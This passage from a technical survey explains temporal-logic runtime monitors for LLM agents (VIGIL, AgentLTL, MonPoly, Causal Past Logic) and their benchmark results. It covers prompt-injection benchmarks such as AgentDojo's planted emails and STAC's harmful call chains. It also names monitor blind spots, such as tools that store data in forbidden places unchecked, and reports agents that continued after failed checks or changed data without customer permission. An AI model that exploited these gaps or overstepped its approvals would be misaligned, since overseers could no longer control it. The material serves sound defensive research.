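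Instead of running an automaton, VIGIL gives the trace and the rule to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For A, it creates one condition per event. In the violating trace above, the condition for step 4 is

merge₄ → (approve₁ ∨ approve₂ ∨ approve₃)

The recorded facts make the left side true and all three parts of the right side false. The solver reports the contradiction and identifies the condition responsible, so the operator can see that step 4 broke the rule. During a run, VIGIL checks this before each call and can block the call. It checks response rules when the run ends.

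A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the skill's documentation into these forms, using the actions and values that appear in the run. The solver then reaches the verdict without the model. Before anyone relies on this arrangement for A, it is worth testing on a run that contains a merge but no approval, because the word "approve" may be missing from that run's vocabulary. By the language's definition, a missing action matches nothing, so the merge correctly breaks the rule. But the implementation also tells the model to mark a rule as unsupported if it cannot connect the rule to the run, so the model might mark A as unsupported instead.

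For their main evaluation, Li and colleagues collected 152 agent runs from two benchmarks and labelled 72 of them as violating a skill's rules. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which permits only listed tool calls, and with Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole trace.

| System | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
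| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

On two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the gap nearly disappeared. VIGIL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.2% on AgentDojo and 96.3% on SafeAgentBench, compared with 91.9% and 96.0% for AgentSpec. This is good evidence that memory makes the difference, but AgentSpec might have done better if Li and colleagues had used its option to search the trajectory with a Python predicate. They instead approximated each rule that depends on earlier events with the closest rule about the pending action.

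The researchers also limited the 152 runs to clear cases, leaving out those with ambiguous rules or too little evidence in the trace, so VIGIL's recall of 95.8% may not carry over to messier runs. In one missed violation, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the source file, but the trace recorded only that the agent had run the script. In one false alarm, the model had translated a rule about *bulk* calendar changes without the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

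The whole process took 4.4 seconds per trace on average. The translation accounted for over 90% of this, and an operator could reuse it for later runs. The solver took 0.27 seconds.

### Warnings, forced stops and training

AgentLTL uses one set of rules to score finished runs, block calls and train models. It has the usual future operators but no past ones, and relies on built-in predicates for much of the ordering. Before(approve, merge) is true if the first approval comes before the first merge. It is false if either never happens, so by itself it would penalise a run in which the reviewer refuses and nobody merges. A correct version of A is

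¬Called(merge) ∨ Before(approve, merge)

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to satisfied rules. During a run, AgentLTL checks only rules that have bad prefixes. It leaves "eventually" rules until the end, when no later call can satisfy them. Some rules can be violated either during a run or at its end. If a procedure requires exactly three test runs, a fourth is an immediate violation, but a monitor cannot detect that there were too few until the agent's run ends.

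Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools were simple arithmetic functions with uninformative names such as `tool_a`. For each task, a program carried out the procedure correctly and derived the rules from the resulting trace, which contained between 2 and 50 calls. Every model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

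- *Baseline*: the agent runs freely and AgentLTL scores the finished trace.
- *Block-and-warn*: the harness blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- *Soft-block*: the harness blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The table gives average compliance and the share of correct answers, both in per cent.

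| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: warn | Compliance: soft-block | Correct: baseline | Correct: warn | Correct: soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
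| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Most lost points came from calls in the wrong order, and a warning lets the agent correct the order and continue. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. The warnings also kept some weaker models from stopping too early. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, with its pass rate for the full sequence of calls rising from 12% to 76%.

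An agent cannot recover once its run is ended, and the steps it never reaches count against it. Elkoussy and Perez say that soft-block gave the worst compliance for four of the seven models, but their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. They also warn that stopping a real transaction halfway can itself do harm, which their arithmetic tools could not show.

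The share of correct answers is a more independent test than the compliance score, which uses the same rules as the harness. Block-and-warn looks worse by this measure. It lowered the share for five of the seven models, and the average rose by two points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied more often, but its share of correct answers fell from 94% to 71%.

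Training on the score produced clearer gains. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to the correct trace. On 39 tasks from two templates not used in training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 62.8% to 80.3%. When they gave the tools unfamiliar names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%, so the model had not just memorised the names. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9.

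The mixed reward makes it impossible to credit these gains to the temporal rules alone. After training, the model still solved none of the tasks from the hardest template, which combines nested loops with branches. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a larger model.

### Rules that nobody has written

In these evaluations, the researchers usually knew what the rules should be. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk, Elkoussy and Perez derived theirs from correct solutions, and Li and colleagues chose runs for which the documentation already stated a rule they could check. The results show how well a monitor applies such rules, but not whether a manager would think of the right rules for a new team of agents or how often those rules would stop harmless work.

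A rule can also be stricter than the task requires. In the AgentLTL baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but followed the full prescribed sequence in only 15% of checks. The prescribed order may matter in a clinic even if the answer is right, but in an arithmetic exercise it may only be the order that the benchmark's program used. The compliance score is calculated the same way in both cases. Elkoussy and Perez also note that a high score does not make a harmful procedure safe.

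In a second study, the closest thing to a field test, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, with dummy versions of the external tools. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34. One confirmed alert was for a plain precedence violation. A Databricks skill tells agents to stop if the command-line tool is out of date, but an agent continued after its version check failed. The researchers did not count missed violations, so the study gives no recall for these skills.

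Some of the confirmed problems broke rules that the skills did not contain. In a bundle from the security firm Trail of Bits, one skill enables a memory checker that reserves a huge range of addresses, and others run testing tools with memory limits that can conflict with it. The documents mention the conflict in separate places, under different option names, but never state a rule that covers the skills together. VIGIL caught the mistake because the researchers had supplied that rule from the memory checker's documentation.

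## Data, time and counting

Requirement B is stricter than A because the approval must be for the version that the Committer merges and must be less than 24 hours old. The formulas used so far cannot express either condition. The proposition *approve* records that an approval took place but not what was approved, and LTL's operators count events rather than hours.

A manager could add a separate proposition for each version of a patch, but would need to know all the versions in advance, and an agent may revise a patch any number of times. The manager could also chain Y operators to check a fixed number of past events, but the team might produce ten events in a day or ten thousand.

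### Requirement B as a formula

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds data values and time limits to temporal formulas. An event has a name and values, so approve(v) is an approval of version v, and every event has a timestamp. The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is") range over the values. Each temporal operator can carry a time window I. The formula φ S_I ψ means the same as φ S ψ, except that the event at which ψ held must also fall within the window: if that event has the timestamp τⱼ and the current event has the timestamp τᵢ, then τᵢ − τⱼ must lie in I. P_I ψ therefore means that ψ held at some event within the window. Requirement B becomes

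G ∀v. (merge(v) → P[0,24) approve(v))

Suppose that merge(v) records the Committer's request to merge version v, that the monitor sees this request before the merge takes effect, and that the log measures time in hours.

| Hour | Event | Latest approval of that version | Does the request obey B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(1) | | |
| 6 | merge(1) | 6 hours ago | yes |
| 8 | merge(2) | none | no |
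| 10 | approve(3) | | |
| 34 | merge(3) | 24 hours ago | no |
| 35 | approve(3) | | |
| 36 | merge(3) | 1 hour ago | yes |

Requirement A would let all four requests through. At hour 8, the recent approval is for the wrong version. At hour 34, the approval is for the right version but has just expired, because the round bracket in [0,24) excludes exactly 24 hours. With [0,24], the request would pass.

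If the reviewer can withdraw an approval, the *since* operator can express that too. The condition for merging becomes ¬withdraw(v) S[0,24) approve(v), so a withdrawal cancels only the approval of that version.

### How MonPoly checks it

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks MFOTL formulas against a log, either while the system runs or afterwards. MonPoly looks for violations, so for requirement B it evaluates the negation:

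`merge(v) AND NOT ONCE[0,24) approve(v)`

This formula omits the quantifier because the values of v that make it true are useful output. On the trace above, MonPoly would report version 2 at hour 8 and version 3 at hour 34.

To get there, it keeps a table of recent approvals, with the time and version of each. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, work through a formula of the same shape. Applied to requirement B, the procedure at each event is:

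1. Collect the versions that the event approves.
2. Delete table entries that are at least 24 hours old, then add the new approvals, replacing any older entry for the same version.
3. Read off the versions in the table, which are the ones with a valid approval.
4. Collect the versions that the event asks to merge.
5. Remove the versions found in step 3 from those found in step 4.
6. Report whatever is left.

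At hour 8 the table contains only version 1, so version 2 is left over. At hour 34 the entries from hours 0 and 10 have expired, and version 3 is left over.

This method works only if every table is finite, so MonPoly restricts the formulas it accepts. By itself, NOT approve(v) is true for infinitely many values of v. In the formula for B, merge(v) comes first and limits v to the versions in the request. MonPoly checks each formula against these restrictions before monitoring starts and reports any part that fails.

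The restrictions can catch out a careful user. In an example from the tool paper, a manager must approve every published report within six days. A first attempt puts "for all managers m" at the front of the formula. If nobody approves a report, then every possible value of m counts as a manager who failed to approve it, and the table would be infinite. MonPoly cannot repair this formula automatically, so the user has to write

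`publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`

The rewriting also corrects the meaning. Read literally, the first attempt requires *every* manager to approve the report.

Monitors need more memory when requirements refer to data. The monitor for requirement A needs one bit, but a monitor for B must store every version approved in the past 24 hours. Without the time window it would have to store every version ever approved, and according to the retrospective, no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. In practice the memory use is often acceptable. In a case study at Google, researchers divided a log of over 26 billion events into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately.

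### Deadlines

Data and time windows also improve the deadline version of requirement C. If the team has 72 hours to handle each vulnerability x, the rule is

G ∀x. (report(x) → F[0,72] handled(x))

Each report now needs its own fix, which the propositional formula did not require. MonPoly accepts this rule but rejects the version without a deadline, because it allows future operators only with an upper time limit. It can detect that 72 hours have passed only from a later timestamp in the log, so if the whole team stops producing events, it doesn't report the violation until the next one. Adding regular clock events to the log avoids this delay.

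A rule can remain unmonitorable even after a deadline is added to part of it. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for formulas of metric temporal logic, which has time windows but no data values. The test rewrites the formula with *until* as its only temporal operator, then counts the negations around each *until* that has no time limit. A monitor can catch every violation if all these counts are odd, and every satisfaction if they are all even.

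For requirement C without data, the two versions are:

- with a deadline: ¬(true U (report ∧ ¬(true U[0,72] handled)))
- without one: ¬(true U (report ∧ ¬(true U handled)))

In the version with a deadline, only the outer *until* lacks a time limit, and it is under one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation. In the other version, the inner *until* also lacks a limit and is under two negations. Because one count is odd and the other even, the formula fails both tests, which agrees with the earlier argument that no monitor can ever decide C.

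The test is sufficient but not necessary, since a formula that fails it may be equivalent to one that passes. It also requires that time advance without bound, because if infinitely many events could fit into one hour, a run could go on forever without reaching its deadline. Amara and colleagues prove similar results for two more expressive timed logics and translate the formulas into monitors automatically.

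Bollig proves that no program can decide, for every timed automaton (a finite automaton with clocks), whether the property it describes is monitorable. The proof turns any timed automaton into a second one whose property is monitorable only if the first accepts every finite timed trace, and checking whether a timed automaton does so is already known to be undecidable. A manager can therefore rely on the syntactic test for rules written as formulas of the right form, but there is no general procedure that works for every timed rule.

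### Totals, rates and averages

Some limits apply to many events together, such as a cap on how much money an agent may spend in a month. MFOTL can express a small fixed count by using one variable per event, but sums and averages need more. MonPoly therefore includes aggregation operators, which work like those in a database query. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu's example limits each user to withdrawals of $10,000 in 30 days. The formula for a violation is

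`(s <- SUM a;u ONCE[0,30] withdraw(u,a) AND tp(i)) AND NOT s <= 10000`

The first part adds up the amounts a for each user u and stores the total in s. In the example log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports a total of $12,000. Charlie's withdrawals of $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60 total $11,000, but they are 40 days apart, so they break no rule.

The expression tp(i), which gives each event's position in the log, is essential here because MonPoly's tables are sets. Without the position, Alice's two identical withdrawals would merge into one entry, the total would be $6,000, and the monitor would miss the violation.

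In stream languages such as RTLola and TeSSLa, users write equations that compute new streams of values, such as the average number of tool calls per minute over the past hour, from incoming ones, and set an alarm for when the result is too high. These languages suit rolling rates and averages, but they are less suited to rules like B, in which the monitor has to match arbitrary names or version numbers across events.

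### Chains of changing links

Suppose the Security agent stores a confidential finding in a folder that syncs to a second folder, which an outside agent can read. Nobody shared the finding with the outside agent directly, but it can reach that agent through a chain of two links. The manager wants to forbid such chains of any length, even though agents open new links during the run.

A first-order formula can express that a link leads from x to y, or that two links lead from x to y through some z, and so on for any fixed number of links. But no single first-order formula can express, for all finite networks, that a chain of any length leads from x to y. That requires *transitive closure*, the relation that holds from x to y whenever such a chain exists.

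*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies this fact to MFOTL and sketches a proof that no MFOTL formula expresses the paper's containment rule for networks of unbounded size. Time operators do not help, because they move between events and do not follow links within one network. In a small deployment where the set of folders is known and bounded, a program can still generate a formula covering every possible chain. But the formula must look up the current links at each event, since a list of paths made at the start goes out of date as soon as an agent opens a new path.

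Recursion removes the limit. If agents only add links, one at a time, a monitor can keep a table of which places can reach which others. After a new link from u to w, x can reach y if it already could, or if x could reach u and w could reach y, counting every place as able to reach itself. Closing a link is harder because the table does not record which route made y reachable. The retrospective lists two MFOTL monitors with a recursion operator, VeriMon and StaticMon. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* similarly extends DejaVu, another monitor for events with data.

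Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues instead combine separate monitors. One tracks links and physical routes, one checks order and timing with MonPoly, and one analyzes text. In one scenario, an agent plans a medical evacuation flight under a protective marking, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text, and then sends the aircraft across the front line. No single monitor has enough information to justify blocking the crossing. The framework runs each call on a copy of the simulated world first, combines the monitors' verdicts, and blocks the real call if the combined verdict is severe enough.

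Without the framework, all nine attacks succeeded in each of two military domains. With all three monitors and the strictest blocking policy, none succeeded, and the framework blocked none of the nine harmless runs in either domain. Each monitor alone, and each pair, let through a substantial share of the attacks. In a test where the agent could react to refusals, it still reached an acceptable outcome in four out of five blocked episodes. These results come from simulations that the researchers designed, and their text monitor searched only for a fixed list of cue words. They also found three tools that could store a record in a forbidden place without triggering the check on links.

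### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied MonPoly and equivalent checkers to agent runs that other researchers had already recorded, to test whether richer formulas catch more real misbehaviour. They divided policies into four classes according to what the verdict depends on.

| Class | What decides the verdict | Example for the code-review team |
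|---|---|---|
| Action-local | the current call | Nobody deletes a file |
| Relational | values in earlier events | The reviewer approved this version |
| Metric | the time since earlier events | The approval is under 24 hours old |
| Content-semantic | the meaning of free text | The summary is not misleading |

Requirement B combines a relational condition with a metric one. The content-semantic class is outside what a formula about tool calls can decide.

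The runs came from three collections. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails and other data can hijack an agent doing banking, travel, Slack or office tasks. The main analysis used AgentDojo's GPT-4o runs without any defence, of which 6,680 contained an attack and 123 were benign. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of ordinary-looking calls ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

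The researchers began with five general rules. Each requires approval before a certain type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing the settings of a device or system. A program assigned tools to these types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
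|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

R-Judge's detection rate is low because most of its unsafe records involve leaked private information, false claims or bad advice, where the harm is in the text. MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. This agreement is strong evidence that the software evaluates the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas are good rules.

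The AgentDojo runs contain no approval events, so the condition "no earlier approval" is always true, and a general rule about unapproved transfers flags every transfer. A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts as the general rules without any temporal logic. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

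Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The program originally treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. It therefore counted every call to `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval, because "slack" contains "ack", and this stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a related mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. A similar problem remains in the study's worked example from STAC. The agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something, and the rule doesn't fire because the first call counts as an approval. It should have fired, since the agent made that call itself and the last step in STAC is always the harmful one.

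### Tying a rule to a payee or recipient

The relational rules did better. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email. The final call is of the same type in both, so the monitor has to compare the payee with earlier data:

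G ∀p. (transfer(p) → P known_payee(p))

Here known_payee(p) records that p appeared as a sender or recipient in account data. The researchers wrote a similar rule for emails that requires the recipient to have appeared earlier in a contact or participant field.

| Tasks | Rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | every transfer type | 79.2% | 44.0% |
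| Banking | transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | every type of sending | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | emails to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign figures for GPT-4o come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs, so Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues pooled the runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The narrower rules removed alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs and 37 of 1,376 benign office runs. They could not have added any, because each narrower rule flags a subset of what the general rule flags, so the paper's extremely small p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The better evidence is that benign alarms fell by almost half in banking while detection fell by about an eighth.

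The improvement was smaller in a complete set of rules, because other general rules still flagged many of the same runs. Replacing the two general rules with the narrower ones reduced alarms on benign runs from 29.0% to 24.2% across all four kinds of task, while detection fell only slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%. An operator could use such a monitor to choose runs for human review, but using it to block calls would be very disruptive.

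A rule is only as reliable as the history it reads.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

None of the three collections could be used to test requirement B. Explicit approval calls appear in 0 of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. No collection has real timestamps, so a 24-hour window cannot be checked.

Better searching would not help much. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they have no chance to approve anything the agent proposes. STAC has several user messages per run. A search of these messages found words of approval in up to 70 chains, but they came before the harmful step in only 3.

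For comparison, they ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark from the verifier experiments described earlier. Its written policy requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing data, and customers send about seven messages per run. The search found explicit customer permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs, compared with 0.6% for STAC. Data was changed in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so roughly four in ten of the runs with a change had no permission that the search could recognise. Some of these agents may have broken the policy, and some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch once approvals are available.

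The researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. In one log, a user consents to a data export at hour 0 and again at hour 50. MonPoly accepts exports at hours 12 and 60 but flags one at hour 48. The paper describes this rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old, but the formula's window, [0,24], also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old. MonPoly also gave the intended verdict on all 1,400 synthetic traces. Because the researchers generated those traces from the same rules that MonPoly checked, this result confirms that the operators work as defined but doesn't show that the rules would catch attacks in practice.

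They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

- *what happened*: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object and recipient
- *where the data came from*: source and trust domain
- *context*: approval ID, session ID, and the state before and after the event

Software that runs an agent has this information at the moment of each call, so it is easy to record. Requirement B needs the timestamp, the action, the object (to identify the version) and the approval ID. The approval column will stay empty unless the workflow gives the reviewer a turn between the proposal and the merge.

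## Several agents without a shared clock

The monitors in the previous sections read a single trace that contains every event in order. Agents on different computers do not produce such a trace. Each agent can record its own events in order, but they have no common clock, and their messages take time to arrive. *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems* (Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez) notes that messages may also arrive out of order, arrive twice or be lost.

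Sorting the records by timestamp can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the TestRunner's clock runs five minutes fast. The tests fail at 10:02, but the TestRunner records 10:07. The Committer receives the failure report at 10:03 and merges the patch anyway at 10:04. In the merged log, the failure comes after the merge, so a monitor would not flag the Committer.

### Causal order and message sequence charts

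Even without a shared clock, the events of one agent happen in the order in which it records them, and an agent must send a message before another can receive it. In 1978 Leslie Lamport combined these two facts into what is now called the causal order. Event *e* precedes event *f* if a chain of local steps and messages leads from *e* to *f*. The causal past of *f* consists of *f* and every event that precedes it. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and the records don't determine which happened first. The causal order is therefore a partial order, unlike a trace, which puts every pair of events in sequence.

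A message sequence chart is a diagram of such a run, with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. Bollig defines it as a set of events with two relations, one linking each event to the same agent's next event and the other linking each send to its receipt. The chart also records the values of the agent's variables after each event. Every receipt needs a matching send, but a message may still be in transit, in which case its send has no receipt. The two relations together must not form a cycle.

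Bollig's main example has a failure report in transit at the moment of a merge decision. A simplified version, without the Security agent and the messages that first handed out the patch, has eight events:

- *TestRunner*: the tests pass (t1), it reports the pass to the Committer (t2), a further check fails (t3), and it reports the failure (t4).
- *Orchestrator*: it proposes the merge to the Committer (o1).
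- *Committer*: it receives the pass report (c1), receives the proposal (c2), and decides whether to merge (c3).

These records fit 50 different sequences. The failure precedes the decision in 46 of them and follows it in the other four.

### Vector clocks

An agent can use a vector clock to track which events are in its causal past. The clock has one counter per agent, which records how many of that agent's events are in the causal past of the current event. All counters start at zero, and an agent adds one to its own counter at each of its events. Every message carries a copy of the sender's clock. When an agent receives a message, it sets each counter to the higher of its current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

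| Event | TestRunner | Orchestrator | Committer |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1: tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t2: sends pass report | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o1: sends proposal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c1: receives pass report | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| t3: further check fails | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| t4: sends failure report | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| c2: receives proposal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| c3: decides | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c4: receives failure report | 4 | 1 | 4 |

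The failure is the TestRunner's third event, but the Committer's clock at c3 has only 2 in the TestRunner column, so the failure is outside the causal past of the decision. The clock at t3 has 0 in the Committer column, so the decision is also outside the causal past of the failure, and the two events are concurrent. The failure enters the Committer's causal past only at c4.

### Requirement D at the moment of the merge

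Under requirement D, a merge must rest on the latest results the Committer could have received. At c3, the latest test result in the Committer's causal past is the pass, so the merge satisfies D. But a monitor that reads a combined log ordered by send time finds the failure before the decision and would block the merge.

The merged log is more useful for working out afterwards how a faulty patch got through. But the Committer cannot base its decision on a report that has not arrived. A central monitor with the power to block merges would have a similar problem, because the message reporting the failure may also reach it late.

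A failure report may be waiting unread in the Committer's queue. On an ordinary reading of D, the Committer "could have received" this report, but the report enters the causal past only when the Committer processes it. The workflow should therefore have the Committer read all waiting reports before it decides.

### Causal Past Logic

Bollig's Causal Past Logic (CPL) lets a developer write D as a guard, a condition that the Committer checks when choosing its next step. CPL keeps the operators Y and S, which here follow a single agent's events, and adds references to other agents.

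| Expression | Meaning at an agent's current event |
|---|---|
| x | the agent's own value of x |
| @B.x | the value of x at the latest event of agent B in the causal past |
| @B(φ) | φ is true at that event of B |

| P_B(φ) | φ is true at some event of B in the causal past |

The guard for the merge is

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
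∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)
```

The first two lines check that both results concern the version in the proposal. The other lines require a pass and a clearance that nothing has cancelled. When the TestRunner starts on a new version, it changes *candidate* and sets *status* to *pending* in a single event. Without the condition on *pending*, a pass for version 1 would count for version 2 while the TestRunner was still checking it, because *candidate* would already be 2 and no failure would have followed the pass.

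If the Committer has heard nothing from the Security agent, directly or through others, both conditions on that agent are false and the guard blocks the merge. But a negated condition such as ¬@Security(status = critical) is true when the Security agent has never reported anything, so a cautious manager should require a clearance, not just the absence of a warning.

CPL adapts PT-DTL, a logic for detecting violations of safety properties without a central monitor, introduced in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). PT-DTL lets one process refer to the latest known state of another, but it assumes that every process knows the others' initial values. In CPL, an agent that nobody has heard from has no known state. CPL also uses the monitoring result to steer the workflow instead of only raising an alarm.

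### How each agent updates its monitor

Each agent runs its own monitor, which stores a vector clock and a table with one row per agent. A row holds the truth value of every part of every guard at that agent's latest known event, along with any variables that other agents' conditions refer to. At each event, the monitor does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, compare the clock in the message with the agent's own. Wherever the message has the higher count for some agent, copy that agent's row from the message. Then combine the clocks.
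2. Save the truth values from the agent's previous event, add one to its own counter, and update its variables.
3. Evaluate every part of every guard, starting with the smallest. For Y and S, use the saved values. For @B, read B's row.
4. Store the results in the agent's own row. If the event is a send, attach the clock and the whole table to the message.

At c3 the Committer's row for the TestRunner dates from t2 and shows a valid pass. The message at c4 has a higher count (4 against 2), so the Committer replaces the row and the guard becomes false. If the two reports had arrived in the opposite order, the Committer would have kept the row from t4, because the late pass report has the lower count. A Committer that always used the last report to arrive would have reverted to the pass.

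Bollig proves that the monitor computes exactly what the logic defines. For every message sequence chart M, event *e* and monitored formula φ, the agent's monitor computes 1 at *e* if and only if M, *e* ⊨ φ, meaning that φ is true at *e* in M. The main step of the proof deals with message receipts. The sender and receiver each know an initial stretch of any third agent's events, so together they know the longer stretch, and the higher of their two counts gives its length. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem but not the implementation's finite tables. The theorem takes the recorded values as given, so a TestRunner that wrongly sets its status to *passed* still gets its patch accepted.

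For the code-review guard with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a separate test with a guard of 16 conditions, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17.0 KB per message, because every message carries a row for each agent. With 8 agents and 128 conditions on 128 variables, the added data reached 58 KB per message. The timings exclude encoding and transmission, but the monitor's processing time is negligible compared with a language model call that takes seconds.

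Bollig also had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra write guards from short descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. All six final versions behaved correctly in the tests. In one run, the coding agent first put S outside the reference to the other agent, so the formula followed the wrong agent's history. It found the mistake with its own tests. Neither task involved matching results to versions, which the merge guard needs.

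### What the guard cannot see

CPL cannot express "no test has failed anywhere by now", because an unreported failure is outside the Committer's causal past. The Committer also cannot tell if the TestRunner crashes after reporting a pass. It keeps seeing the pass, because a crashed agent and one with nothing new to report both send no messages.

The Committer could ask for a fresh result just before merging, but the TestRunner might find a failure immediately after answering. To rule this out, the TestRunner would have to finish its checks and start no new ones until the merge was complete, and the team would lose some of the benefit of working in parallel.

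Coding agents can also affect one another without messages. If the Security agent edits a file and the TestRunner reads it, the chart shows no connection between them unless the developer records the edit and the read as a message. An outside agent that does not run the monitor can cause a similar gap by passing on a result without the clock and table that came with it.

### Fixing who may send what next

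After the Committer evaluates its guard, the other agents may need to know which branch it chose. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a framework built to handle this, which includes CPL. The developer writes one workflow for the whole team and names the agent that decides each branch and loop. ZipperGen then derives a local program for each agent. This approach is called choreographic programming.

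Agents may need more messages than the developer wrote. For example, suppose agent A repeatedly tosses a coin, and agent B must take one step for every head. If the workflow contains no message from A to B, B can't tell how many steps to take. ZipperGen therefore adds a control message from A to B in each round. More generally, the agent that decides a branch or loop informs every agent that takes part in it.

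Bollig and colleagues prove that, apart from these control messages, the local programs together produce exactly the runs that the workflow describes. They also prove that the programs are free of deadlock, meaning that every partial run can continue to a complete one. These guarantees assume nothing about a model call except that it returns a value of the right type, and they hold even if a language model wrote the workflow.

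A workflow without deadlocks can still be unsafe. In the paper's opening example, a Planner sends a plan to a human Reviewer and then to an Executor, without waiting for the critique. The Executor may carry out the plan before the Reviewer has read it. Requirement A would forbid this. A developer can satisfy it by placing execution after approval in the workflow, because the local programs preserve that order.

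Multiparty session types also start from a description of the whole conversation. A global type contains steps such as *p* → *q*, meaning that *p* sends to *q*, and yields a local type for each participant that specifies what it may send or receive next. In the standard theory, this works only if a participant that isn't told about a choice behaves consistently in every branch of that choice. ZipperGen avoids this restriction by sending control messages. Neither method settles D by itself, because the messages at c1 and c2 may follow the protocol whether or not the test result is still valid.

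Type checkers can compare an ordinary program with its local type before it runs, but not a language model. One alternative is to enforce the protocol from outside. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) turns a global type into a monitor at the network boundary. The monitor can also check conditions on message values, such as a number being positive.

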